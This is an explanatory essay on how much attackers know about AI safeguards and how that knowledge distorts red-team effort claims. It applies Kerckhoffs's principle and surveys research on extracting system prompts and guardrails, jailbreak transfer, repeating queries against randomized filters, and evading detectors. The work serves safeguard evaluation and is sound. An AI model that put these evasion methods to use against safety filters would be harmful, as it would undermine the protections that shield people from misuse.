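# Attacker Knowledge of the Defense in AI Red-Team Effort Claims

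## Red-team effort claims and Kerckhoffs's principle

Companies that run large AI models build in safeguards to keep the models from helping with serious harm, such as making a weapon or attacking a computer system. They also ask people to try to defeat these safeguards, and some companies report how much work it took. Such a report is called an effort claim. It states how much time, computing power, money or expertise testers spent trying to defeat a safeguard, or how many queries they used, whether or not they succeeded. Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from the cryptography of the 1880s, holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows its design. The principle matters for effort claims because the work an attack takes depends on what the attacker knows at the start.

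### Safeguards and the people who attack them

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, uses the term for the technical measures developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a set of safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Separate models called classifiers flag or block harmful text. An input classifier checks every request before it reaches the assistant, and an output classifier checks the request and the answer together. Both log what they block. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then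 a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. The red team may be employees, contractors or outsiders, and the developer pays or otherwise rewards them for showing that they can get through. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain, so that an attacker doesn't need to start again with each new question. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

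In a hypothetical example, a company hires a small team to red-team its assistant, and the team finds its first universal jailbreak after 200 hours of work in total. The company then makes an effort claim by reporting that a universal jailbreak took 200 hours of red teaming. If the team had found none, the company could have reported 200 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. That would be a weaker effort claim, because nobody knows whether the team would have found one in hour 201.

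To interpret the number, a reader needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The safety case counts a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Two hundred hours is a lot for such a novice but very little for a state.

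### Why evaluators count hours

A verdict of "secure" would be more useful than a number of hours, but testers cannot deliver one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described preventing all unauthorized use as "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. A series of failed attacks falls far short of this proof, and the paper says that testing protection by sample cases "provides almost no information". By then, penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to.

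Even when testers cannot show that a system has no vulnerabilities, they can report how much effort it took to find one. An evaluator can then compare that effort with the resources an attacker has. The AI Security Institute presents this approach as the way to connect red-team results to decisions about releasing a model, which otherwise rest on a "patchwork of disconnected evidence".

Clymer and colleagues work out the comparison in detail. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member then tries to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer grades every answer from 0, no help, to 1, as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent. Bans would make the test slow and erratic, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have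 banned them, and adds time to their score. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks, and its results determine how much time to add. Finally, the developer combines and extrapolates the curves.

An "uplift model" then compares the extra hours that the safeguards impose with a distribution of how long would-be attackers are prepared to work. This gives an estimate of how much risk the assistant adds relative to a world without it. The model is unnecessary when jailbreaking the assistant clearly takes more time than its answers would save, because most users with bad intentions then have no reason to bother.

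The risk estimate depends directly on the hours of red-team effort, so an error in the hours carries over into the estimate. The evaluation is meant to err on the safe side. The safety case therefore has to show that the main test gives a lower bound on how effective the safeguards are, and that red-team members are on average more competent than individual novices, "competitively resourced, and well-incentivized". It must also show that they have affordances equal to or greater than a novice's. It matters a good deal whether those affordances include a description of the filters. A real attacker who knows something about the filters that the testers did not know may get through faster than they did, however skilled they were, in which case the test did not give a lower bound.

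### Kerckhoffs's second requirement

Cryptographers met this problem much earlier. In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. Three were practical: it should work over the telegraph, one person should be able to carry and operate it, and it should be easy to use. Kerckhoffs wrote that everybody agreed on those and that the dispute was about the other three. The system should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it should be able to "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands" (translation reprinted by Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*). Correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

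The second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, makes sense only with a distinction he drew a little further on. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system (its tables, code dictionaries and machines), not the key. For example, the cipher he traces back to Julius Caesar moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The mechanism is the rule that letters move, and the key is the number of places. An enemy who doesn't know the method may puzzle over a message for some time, but one who does can quickly try all of the roughly 25 possible shifts. Nearly all the protection comes from keeping the mechanism secret, so it is permanently lost once an enemy learns the mechanism.

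Kerckhoffs argued that even if every clerk is honest, a secret system held by a great many people can be compromised in any engagement in which one of them takes part. For this reason he condemned the code dictionary then in use in the French army. He thought the Austrian colonel Fleissner's improved grille, a metal plate with holes through which one writes the message, was ingenious, but he rejected it because it also depended on secrecy. He concluded that the army should accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. He granted that no such cipher could be mathematically unbreakable, but he thought one could be unbreakable in practice, and that this was enough.

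Part of the article is in effect a dispute about effort claims. Some authorities held that a field cipher only needed to withstand a codebreaker for three or four hours, because orders in war soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs thought this argument was plausible but wrong, for two reasons. First, many messages stay sensitive for longer than a day, such as those from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him. Second, and more relevant to AI, once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every later message in the same key. A universal jailbreak similarly takes effort to find but almost none to reuse, at least until the developer notices and patches it.

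Kerckhoffs also had reason to distrust the estimates themselves. A French general had written that nobody could read ciphers of a certain class, or only with unheard-of difficulty. Yet during the Russo-Turkish war, a staff officer at the war ministry read a coded dispatch in a few hours without the key, because the official who held it was away. Kerckhoffs said that a moderately experienced codebreaker would need less than an hour to find the key to some of the systems that professors were recommending for war.

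The slogan "no security through obscurity" leaves out part of Kerckhoffs's principle. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget the third requirement, that users must be able to replace the key. The principle allows a secret if it is small and its owner can change it after a leak. Whether any part of an AI safeguard fits that description is a separate question.

### Shannon's informed enemy

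Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. Shannon defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁ to Tₘ, each with a probability of use. The key selects one transformation, Tᵢ, which turns the original message M into the enciphered message E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes "that the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and its probability and lacks only the value of i.

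Codebreakers often do not know what system they face, and Shannon addressed this objection to assuming that they do. His first answer was that ignorance of the system can be treated as part of the key. If the codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type is the first piece of the key. By Shannon's own measures, this can add very little uncertainty. Three equally likely types amount to about 1.6 bits, while the key of a simple substitution cipher, one of the 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, amounts to about 88. The uncertainty from a new design that the enemy has never imagined is harder to quantify, and Shannon's second answer applies there. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

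Shannon also defined effort. The work characteristic W(N) is the average work, "measured say in man hours", needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text, averaged over all messages and keys. W(N) typically falls as the codebreaker collects more text, then levels off. A good practical cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as the users will send under one key, so that the enemy gives up or gets the answer too late to use it.

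Shannon adds the condition, in a footnote, that the codebreaker knows the system. He describes the contest between designer and codebreaker as a game in which the designer picks a system and the codebreaker then picks a method of attack. The value of the game is the average work that this method requires. Write W(S, A) for the work that method A takes against system S (the notation is not Shannon's). The strength of S is then the smallest W(S, A) over all available methods, and the designer tries to make that minimum as large as possible. A codebreaker who has to choose A without knowing S may pick the best method by luck, but on average he can do no better than the informed one, and usually he does worse.

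Shannon also warned that it is not enough for a system to resist the usual methods of attack. Designers had built many systems to resist every known method, but those systems then gave rise to new methods that broke them. The same warning applies to any team that has a list of standard attacks.

### Open design and work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder extended Kerckhoffs's principle from ciphers to computers as "open design", one of their eight rules for designing protection: "The design should not be secret." A mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the design without the review weakening the protection, and a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for the purpose. Secrecy is also unrealistic for any widely distributed system. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that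 some people used to military security agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but still wanted to keep the design secret, because secrecy can make breaking in harder.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also borrows the work factor principle from physical security, which compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Somebody who types one every ten seconds (an assumed rate) needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs about half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker as well as the mechanism.

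Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, fits computers "only imperfectly". Possible passwords can be counted, but many other mechanisms can be defeated only indirectly, such as by searching for an implementation error, and the length of such a search is very hard to estimate. Most AI safeguards are of this second kind. To get past refusal training, a red team looks for something the developer overlooked rather than trying every possibility. An effort claim therefore reports how long a search took, and people who know where to look search faster.

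### How much of the figure is secrecy?

Suppose the testers at the invented company started with no information about the safeguards. They spent 150 of their 200 hours working out that a second classifier was reading the assistant's answers, and roughly what it reacted to. The attack itself took the other 50. The 200-hour figure is correct for an attacker who starts with as little information as the testers did and gets no help, but an attacker who has talked to a former employee, read a careless blog post or bought the testers' notes would need only 50.

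This difference also affects the risk estimate. Suppose one in twenty would-be attackers is prepared to spend 200 hours on the safeguards, and one in four is prepared to spend 50 (these proportions are also invented). A leak of the design would then multiply the number who get through by five, even though the safeguards had not changed. The published figure shows only the total effort, so readers cannot see this effect from it. Before relying on the figure, they need to know what the testers knew and, if the testers did not know the defense, how much of the reported effort was due to its secrecy rather than the defense itself.

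## Which parts of an AI safeguard can count as a secret

A codebreaker who works without the key gives a fair test of a cipher, because real attackers won't have the key either and its users can change it if it leaks. A red team that doesn't know how an AI safeguard's filters work gives an equally fair test only if real attackers won't know those details either and the defenders can change them if they leak, and most parts of a safeguard don't meet both conditions.

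### Two conditions for an acceptable secret

The question of what a defender may keep secret came up before chatbots were common, in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that an image classifier gets them wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, but they let the defender hold back a small amount of information if it meets two conditions. The secret must be easily replaceable, meaning the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers.

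The first condition is close to Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents can change the key at will. The second matters more for AI than it did for a field cipher, because anyone with an account on an AI service can send thousands of messages of their choosing and see the responses, while an enemy codebreaker in the 1880s mostly had only the messages he intercepted.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the conditions by contrasting two uses of random numbers. In one, the defender picks a single random vector v (a list of numbers) and adds it to every output of the network. If the network gives an input x the scores f(x), the user sees y = f(x) + v. An attacker who knows the network can compute f(x) and subtract it from y to get v. Suppose the network scores a photograph 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", and the service returns 0.75 and 0.25. Then v is (0.05, −0.05), and the attacker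 can subtract it from every later answer. The defender could easily replace v with a new random vector, but the new one would stay secret only until the attacker's next query.

In the other use, the defense draws fresh randomness for each request. An attacker who works out the random vector r₁ in the first answer learns nothing about r₂ in the second, because the draws are independent. This holds even if the attacker knows the distribution they come from. The secret is replaced automatically with every request, and the paper accepts this kind of secret as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

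### The parts of a safeguard

The same two conditions can sort the parts of a typical AI safeguard. The replacement costs below are reasoned estimates, not measurements.

| Part | How it could leak | Can queries extract it? | What would replacing it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a filter | The developer announces it, staff mention it, or a block notice gives it away | Yes, often with one blocked request | No replacement exists; the developer can only remove the filter or add another |
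| Architecture | Research papers, former staff, resemblance to a public model | Partly; researchers have measured the width of a hosted model this way | A redesign, a new training run and new tests |
| Written rules on what to block | Published usage policies, instructions to the people who label examples, staff | Largely, because refusals and answers mark out the boundary | New wording is cheap, but new substance changes what the safeguard blocks |
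| Training data and method | Papers, public datasets, labelling contractors | Partly, through the mistakes that the classifier makes | New data and a training run; new data about the same harms will resemble the old |
| Weights | Theft, staff, a public model underneath | Exact weights only in small part; behaviour more easily | A training run and new tests, after which old attacks may still work |
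| Thresholds | Staff, configuration files | Roughly, from which texts get through | Seconds, but only a narrow range of settings is usable |
| Hidden system prompt | Publication, software shipped to customers, staff | Often in substance, seldom word for word | Some rewriting and testing, after which the new prompt can leak in the same way |
| Per-request randomness | Staff may reveal the distribution, which does no harm | No, provided that nobody can predict the draws | Nothing; each request gets a new draw |

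Only the randomness in the last row meets both conditions. A threshold, the score above which a classifier blocks a text, is quick to change but makes a poor secret because few settings are usable. If the developer sets it too low, the classifier blocks many harmless users, and if it is too high, the classifier misses too much harmful text. If 20 settings were tolerable (an invented number), the choice among them would hold log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information by Shannon's measure, which is less than one random letter of a password. Whether a filter exists at all is at most one bit.

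The written rules can't count as a secret either, but for a different reason. If they leak, the developer can't switch to guarding against something else. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent still has to block them after its rulebook leaks.

### What researchers have extracted

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its internal parts or to build a copy that behaves like it. In the most exact result, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*) recovered one complete layer of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width (how many numbers the model uses internally to represent a piece of text) of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish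 them. Recovering the whole layer from those versions would have cost an estimated $2,000 to $8,000, and the researchers did not try it.

This is good evidence that queries can reveal an architectural detail the developer has withheld, but it is much weaker evidence about weights in general. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than a single layer, and they thought that learning that layer had no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI and Google have also changed their services to block this extraction or make it more expensive.

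Copying behaviour needs less precision. According to *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), imitating commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, costs under $300. The queries cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Cohere's was easier to copy, probably because Cohere had built it on a variant of BERT, a public model. The component that splits text into pieces, which Cohere had published, revealed this origin. The paper recommends that companies start from a model that attackers would find hard to guess. A safety classifier adapted from a public model may have the same problem, since an attacker who guesses the starting model has less left to learn.

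Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained a small open model to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees. That rate comes from multiple-choice questions about values, across nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so a copy could score well and still block different texts from the original. On a set of known jailbreaks, one automated judge gave ChatGPT a harmfulness score of 0.025 and the copy 0.201, where lower is safer, so the copy was a good deal weaker. An attacker could still use the copy for practice if attacks that beat it also beat ChatGPT.

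A hidden system prompt is the set of instructions that a company puts in front of the user's text. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim to have extracted the prompts of all 41 commercial models they tested, using an automated agent with only an ordinary user's access, but their evidence is weaker than that claim. For most of the models, they had no true prompt to compare with. They counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts gave similar answers, and they acknowledge that this measures agreement rather than accuracy. Only 2% of the results were verbatim. Another 29% contained specific rules, and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model might recite even without a prompt. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and six of those never got it right however the agent asked.

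The tests with known prompts are more convincing. Across four leading models, the average similarity between the extracted and the real prompt was 0.719, where 1 is a perfect match. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity by only 6%, and a defense that listed known extraction methods reduced it by 18.4%. Some prompts had also become public without extraction attacks on the model. xAI published Grok's, and others had recovered prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from the software that customers install.

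OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of security risks widely used by software developers, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. OWASP's reason is that attackers can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application, even if they never recover the exact wording. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renames the risk "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any context that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back.

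### Why retraining is not a new key

Suppose a classifier's weights leak, and the developer trains a replacement from a new random starting point on similar data. Nearly all the weights will differ, but the two classifiers will agree about most texts because the developer trained both to block the same things. They may well share mistakes too, and an attack that exploits a shared mistake will transfer, meaning that it works on a model other than the one the attacker made it for. The leaked weights can therefore still help an attacker after the developer replaces them, whereas an old cipher key is useless against messages encrypted with a new one.

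Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured jailbreak transfer across 380 pairings of 20 open models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from each model. They also measured how similarly the two models in each pairing represent harmless prompts internally. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so dissimilarity doesn't guarantee safety.

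The study tested chat models rather than filters, and most of the pairs differed more than two versions of one classifier would. If anything, this suggests that a classifier and its retrained successor would share more weaknesses than a typical pair of those models, but the study did not measure that case.

Jailbreaks do not always transfer from one model to another. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 models that read both pictures and text, and generally found little or no transfer. The exceptions show how retraining affects transfer. When two models started from identical weights and one had extra training data, an image made for the first raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was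 made for. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the image raised the score from a baseline of about 30% to about 40%. Adding a separate training stage stopped transfer.

So retraining sometimes does work as a replacement, at least against attacks of this kind, but the developer cannot tell beforehand how much has to change. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They also found that an image made to work on eight close relatives of a model at once usually transferred to that model almost perfectly. An attacker who keeps copies of several past versions of a classifier may similarly be able to build attacks that transfer to the current one.

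An attacker can succeed even if only a few old jailbreaks still work after the developer retrains the classifier. For example, if an attacker has ten working jailbreaks and each independently has a 20% chance of surviving retraining (invented figures), the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though retraining defeats 80% of them on average. If the classifier worked like a proper secret key, changing it would leave the attacker no better off than starting again.

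Retraining on the leaked attacks is often a worthwhile repair to the mechanism, because it can fix the mistakes those attacks exploit. But it doesn't show that an attacker who understood the old classifier would take as long as a newcomer to find the next mistake.

### The case for treating weights as a key

One can reasonably argue that weights should count as a key anyway. A large model has billions of them, far too many to guess, and most developers of commercial models keep them private. No known method can recover more than one layer by querying a service like those Carlini and colleagues tested in 2024. A public architecture with secret weights therefore looks much like a public cipher with a private key.

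Weights differ from a cipher key in what an attacker has to find. An attacker can get past a classifier with one harmful text that it passes, whereas a codebreaker facing a good cipher has to find the key or something equivalent, and a long key makes that search long. Many different sets of weights would pass the same text, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard the text is to find, and even a classifier with ten billion weights could pass a harmful text that is easy to find.

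An attacker can also develop attacks on a different model and use them against the target. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses defenses that hide a model's gradients, the signals that attackers follow when they search for an input that the model gets wrong. Adversarial examples found on another model did more damage to the defended model than examples computed on the defended model itself. Angell and colleagues found something similar when they trained one chat model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals, and then attacked the imitator. These attacks transferred better than attacks on the same model before it had learned to imitate. An attacker could therefore learn something useful about the target's weaknesses from its harmless answers, although those answers revealed none of its weights.

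Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defense with a public algorithm and a secret component. The attacker knows the architecture and training data and can see the outputs. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) explicitly applies the two conditions. The system uses a secret key to scramble each image before the model reads it, and the paper claims that nobody can extract the key from the model or its training data. But changing the key means retraining the model, so the key is not easy to replace in a large system.

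*Sitatapatra* (2019) has a more modest goal. It builds different keys into different copies of a network so that attacks on one copy fail on the others. According to the paper, an opponent who can observe one copy's inputs and outputs can still construct attacks on that copy. Using different keys could help a manufacturer whose devices have many owners, although the paper considers it impractical to give every cheap mass-market device its own key. It would be much less useful to an AI company that serves all its customers from the same model, because an attack that works on that model would work across the whole service.

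Keeping weights private is still worthwhile because an attacker who has them can search for attacks offline, without bans or query fees. A test without access to the weights can also be realistic if real attackers won't have them either. But keeping the weights private doesn't justify treating them as a password and assuming that an attacker without them has to guess.

### Randomness and persistent attackers

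Per-request randomness meets both conditions, so it is an acceptable secret, but it is not necessarily a strong defense. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness called the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Suppose a randomized filter catches a harmful request with probability p each time, and the attacker sends the same request N times. If the draws are independent, the chance that the filter catches every attempt is pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 50, that is about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. A filter without randomness gives the same verdict on all 50 attempts.

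Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three published defenses for image classifiers by reusing the same random numbers. Two were almost as robust without it under their designers' recommended settings. The third, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image and then uses another model to clean it. Under attack, the original classified 88% of images correctly, while a version that used the same noise every time classified 67% correctly. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and cycling through three matched the original. Fresh randomness helped DiffPure a little, but most of the protection came from the cleaning step, which does not need to be secret.

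Chatbots usually have some randomness already, because they choose each word by a weighted random draw. A jailbreak that fails on the first attempt may therefore succeed unchanged on the tenth. Repeating it requires no skill because a script can send the queries, so the attacker's main obstacle is likely to be the developer noticing the repeated attempts and banning the account.

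## Levels of attacker knowledge, access and feedback

Evaluators often call a red-team test "black-box", meaning that the testers could send inputs to the system and see its outputs but could not look inside it. The label indicates roughly what the testers could do, but not what anyone told them about the safeguards or what they learned from each failed attempt. Either can considerably change the number of hours a successful attack takes.

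### Three things that "black-box" runs together

Attacker knowledge is what the attacker has learned or inferred about how the defense works. Attacker access is what the attacker can do with the system, from sending prompts to reading its weights. Feedback is the information the attacker gets from the system or the test organisers after each attempt.

An attacker's knowledge, access and feedback vary independently. A former employee of an AI company may know exactly what each classifier is trained to detect but have only an ordinary account, which lets him send prompts and read replies. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can read every number in the model. But if the developer hasn't published its training method, she doesn't know which requests it trained the model to refuse, or how. Feedback can differ even when knowledge and access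 are the same. Two companies might run identical filters, but one might return a blank error while the other reports that its output classifier blocked the answer.

Researchers who attack image classifiers have used the label "black-box" just as loosely. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 such attacks and sorted them by what they assumed about the attacker. The label covers both a malware writer who cannot query the victim's scanner before sending the malware and an attacker who has the whole model on her own hardware, inside a secure enclave that hides its parameters, and can query it as often as she likes. The difference also affected published comparisons. A newer attack had been reported to beat an older one, but the claim no longer held when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same resources.

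### Zero, limited and perfect knowledge

The usual scale of attacker knowledge goes back to research on malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. They listed what an attacker might know: the training data, how the system turns a file into numbers, the type of learning algorithm, the trained classifier, and its responses to files the attacker chooses. They then defined two levels, perfect and limited knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the classifier's type and how it represents files, but has neither the classifier nor its training data and must collect similar data elsewhere.

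*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses three levels of attacker knowledge in its study of detectors, separate mechanisms that flag images that seem to have been altered to fool the main classifier. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier as if it were undefended. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how it was trained, but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner credit all three levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper defines only limited and perfect knowledge.

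Under these definitions, perfect knowledge of a chatbot includes its parameters, which an attacker can get only through direct access to the model. A red team that has read every design document but can only send prompts therefore has limited knowledge. Few people who attack a commercial chatbot are likely to have zero knowledge, because most will at least suspect that it has filters. An uninformed red team probably falls between zero and limited knowledge.

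Testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge gives an upper bound on how badly an attack can degrade the system. This makes the test useful even though attackers are unlikely to get the trained parameters, according to *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection.

The bound follows because each attacker has everything that the less informed one has and can ignore the extra information. If W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the least work that a successful attack takes with zero, limited and perfect knowledge (the notation is not Carlini and Wagner's), then W₂ ≤ W₁ ≤ W₀. An attack that succeeds with zero knowledge also succeeds at the higher levels, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether the defense can be beaten may stop there. If no attack succeeds with perfect knowledge, none will succeed with less. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered a limited-knowledge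 test interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded.

If uninformed testers break a defense, an equally skilled informed team should be able to break it too, but an effort claim also requires knowing how long that team would take. If the uninformed testers needed 200 hours, the informed team should need at most 200, but it might need 190 or 5. The evaluator still has to run the informed test to find out.

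### Ten detectors at three levels

Carlini and Wagner applied the three levels to ten detectors that seven papers had proposed within about a year. The study is old and covers image classifiers, so its percentages don't predict how well a chatbot's filters would work, but few other studies have tested so many defenses at different levels of attacker knowledge.

Three of the detectors used a second neural network to spot altered images. Three used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main directions in which data vary. Two used other statistical tests, and two relied on blurring or randomness. Carlini and Wagner tested them mainly on MNIST (70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object). They recorded whether altered images got past each detector and how much alteration this took. A detector that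 forces the attacker to make visible changes is of some use even if the attacker gets past it.

Even at zero knowledge, when the attacker didn't know a detector was there, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, mainly because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. Another detector worked on the digit images only because their edges are nearly always blank, and it found no difference between natural and altered images in CIFAR-10.

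All ten detectors failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the detectors that used a second network caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew its parameters got through every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than if there had been no detector.

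Carlini and Wagner report limited-knowledge tests for five of the ten defenses. In one, they split the training images in half, trained the defender's model on one half, and let the attacker practise on a similar model trained on the other. This defense was a single network trained both to classify digits and to flag altered ones, so the attacker did not have the parameters of either part. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Hiding the parameters made it harder, raising the average alteration from 2.26 with perfect knowledge to 5.3 on the study's scale. But the increase was almost the same for a network with no defense, from 2.05 to 5.1. With the parameters hidden, the defense itself added only about 4% to the alteration.

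The most resilient detector ran the classifier many times with different parts switched off at random and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught the zero-knowledge attacker 75% of the time on the digits and 95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt with perfect knowledge also failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, but they succeeded after changing their approach. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that beating this detector on CIFAR-10 took nearly five times as much alteration as before, though the changes were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

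If the testers had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge. Testers who know how a defense works may still not find the best way to use that knowledge, so even an informed test can overstate the effort an attack needs.

Carlini and Wagner also found that this detector was nearly as hard to attack when the attacker knew its parameters, and they counted this in its favour. This presumably fits Kerckhoffs's view that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret.

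### Three access settings

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three settings for language models, based on the attacker's access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and parameters, can observe internal states, and can compute how any change to an input would affect the output. In the black-box setting with output scores, the attacker can send any input and see the score the model gives to every possible next piece of text. In the black-box setting with outputs only, which is the strictest, the attacker sees just the final text or label.

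The scores can be informative even when the text is not. Suppose a model refuses a request, and the attacker rewords it and gets the same refusal. The text alone doesn't show whether the new wording came closer to working, but an attacker who also sees the scores might find that the probability of a refusal had fallen from 99% to 90% (invented figures) and conclude that the new wording was an improvement.

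Other researchers draw the boundaries elsewhere. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes access to these probabilities as grey-box, a middle category for limited access to a model's inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but its black-box category also includes querying a version of the model without refusal training or with its classifiers switched off, which an ordinary user can't do. A test described only as black-box could therefore have involved any of several kinds of access.

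None of these settings determines what the attacker knows. In one of their attacks on published defenses, Nasr and colleagues gave an attacking model the methods section of the paper describing the defense, but the model could only query the defended system and see the responses and a score for each attempt. It had detailed information about the design but no access to the weights. The success rates Nasr and colleagues report are not effort claims, because they assumed a large computing budget in every setting to learn whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break.

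### What each attempt reveals

Feedback can matter more than either knowledge or access. A thief might know exactly how a lock with four wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, works and be able to try as many combinations as she likes. If she learns only whether the lock opens, she needs about 5,000 tries on average. If a light shows which wheels are correct after each try, she needs at most ten. She can try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, which reveals every digit by the ninth try, and then open the lock on the tenth.

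AI safeguards can be placed on a similar scale. At the lowest level, the attacker submits something and gets no response. At the next, the attacker gets a block notice and learns only that the attempt failed. A more detailed notice might also name the layer responsible, such as refusal training, the input classifier or the output classifier. The hypothetical red team that spent most of its time working out the second classifier would have learned from the first such notice that the classifier existed, but not what triggered it. Attackers can therefore gain knowledge from feedback as a test goes on. Biggio and colleagues listed feedback as a kind of attacker knowledge, but an effort claim should record it separately, because two teams that start with the same briefing can know very different amounts by the second day if they get different feedback.

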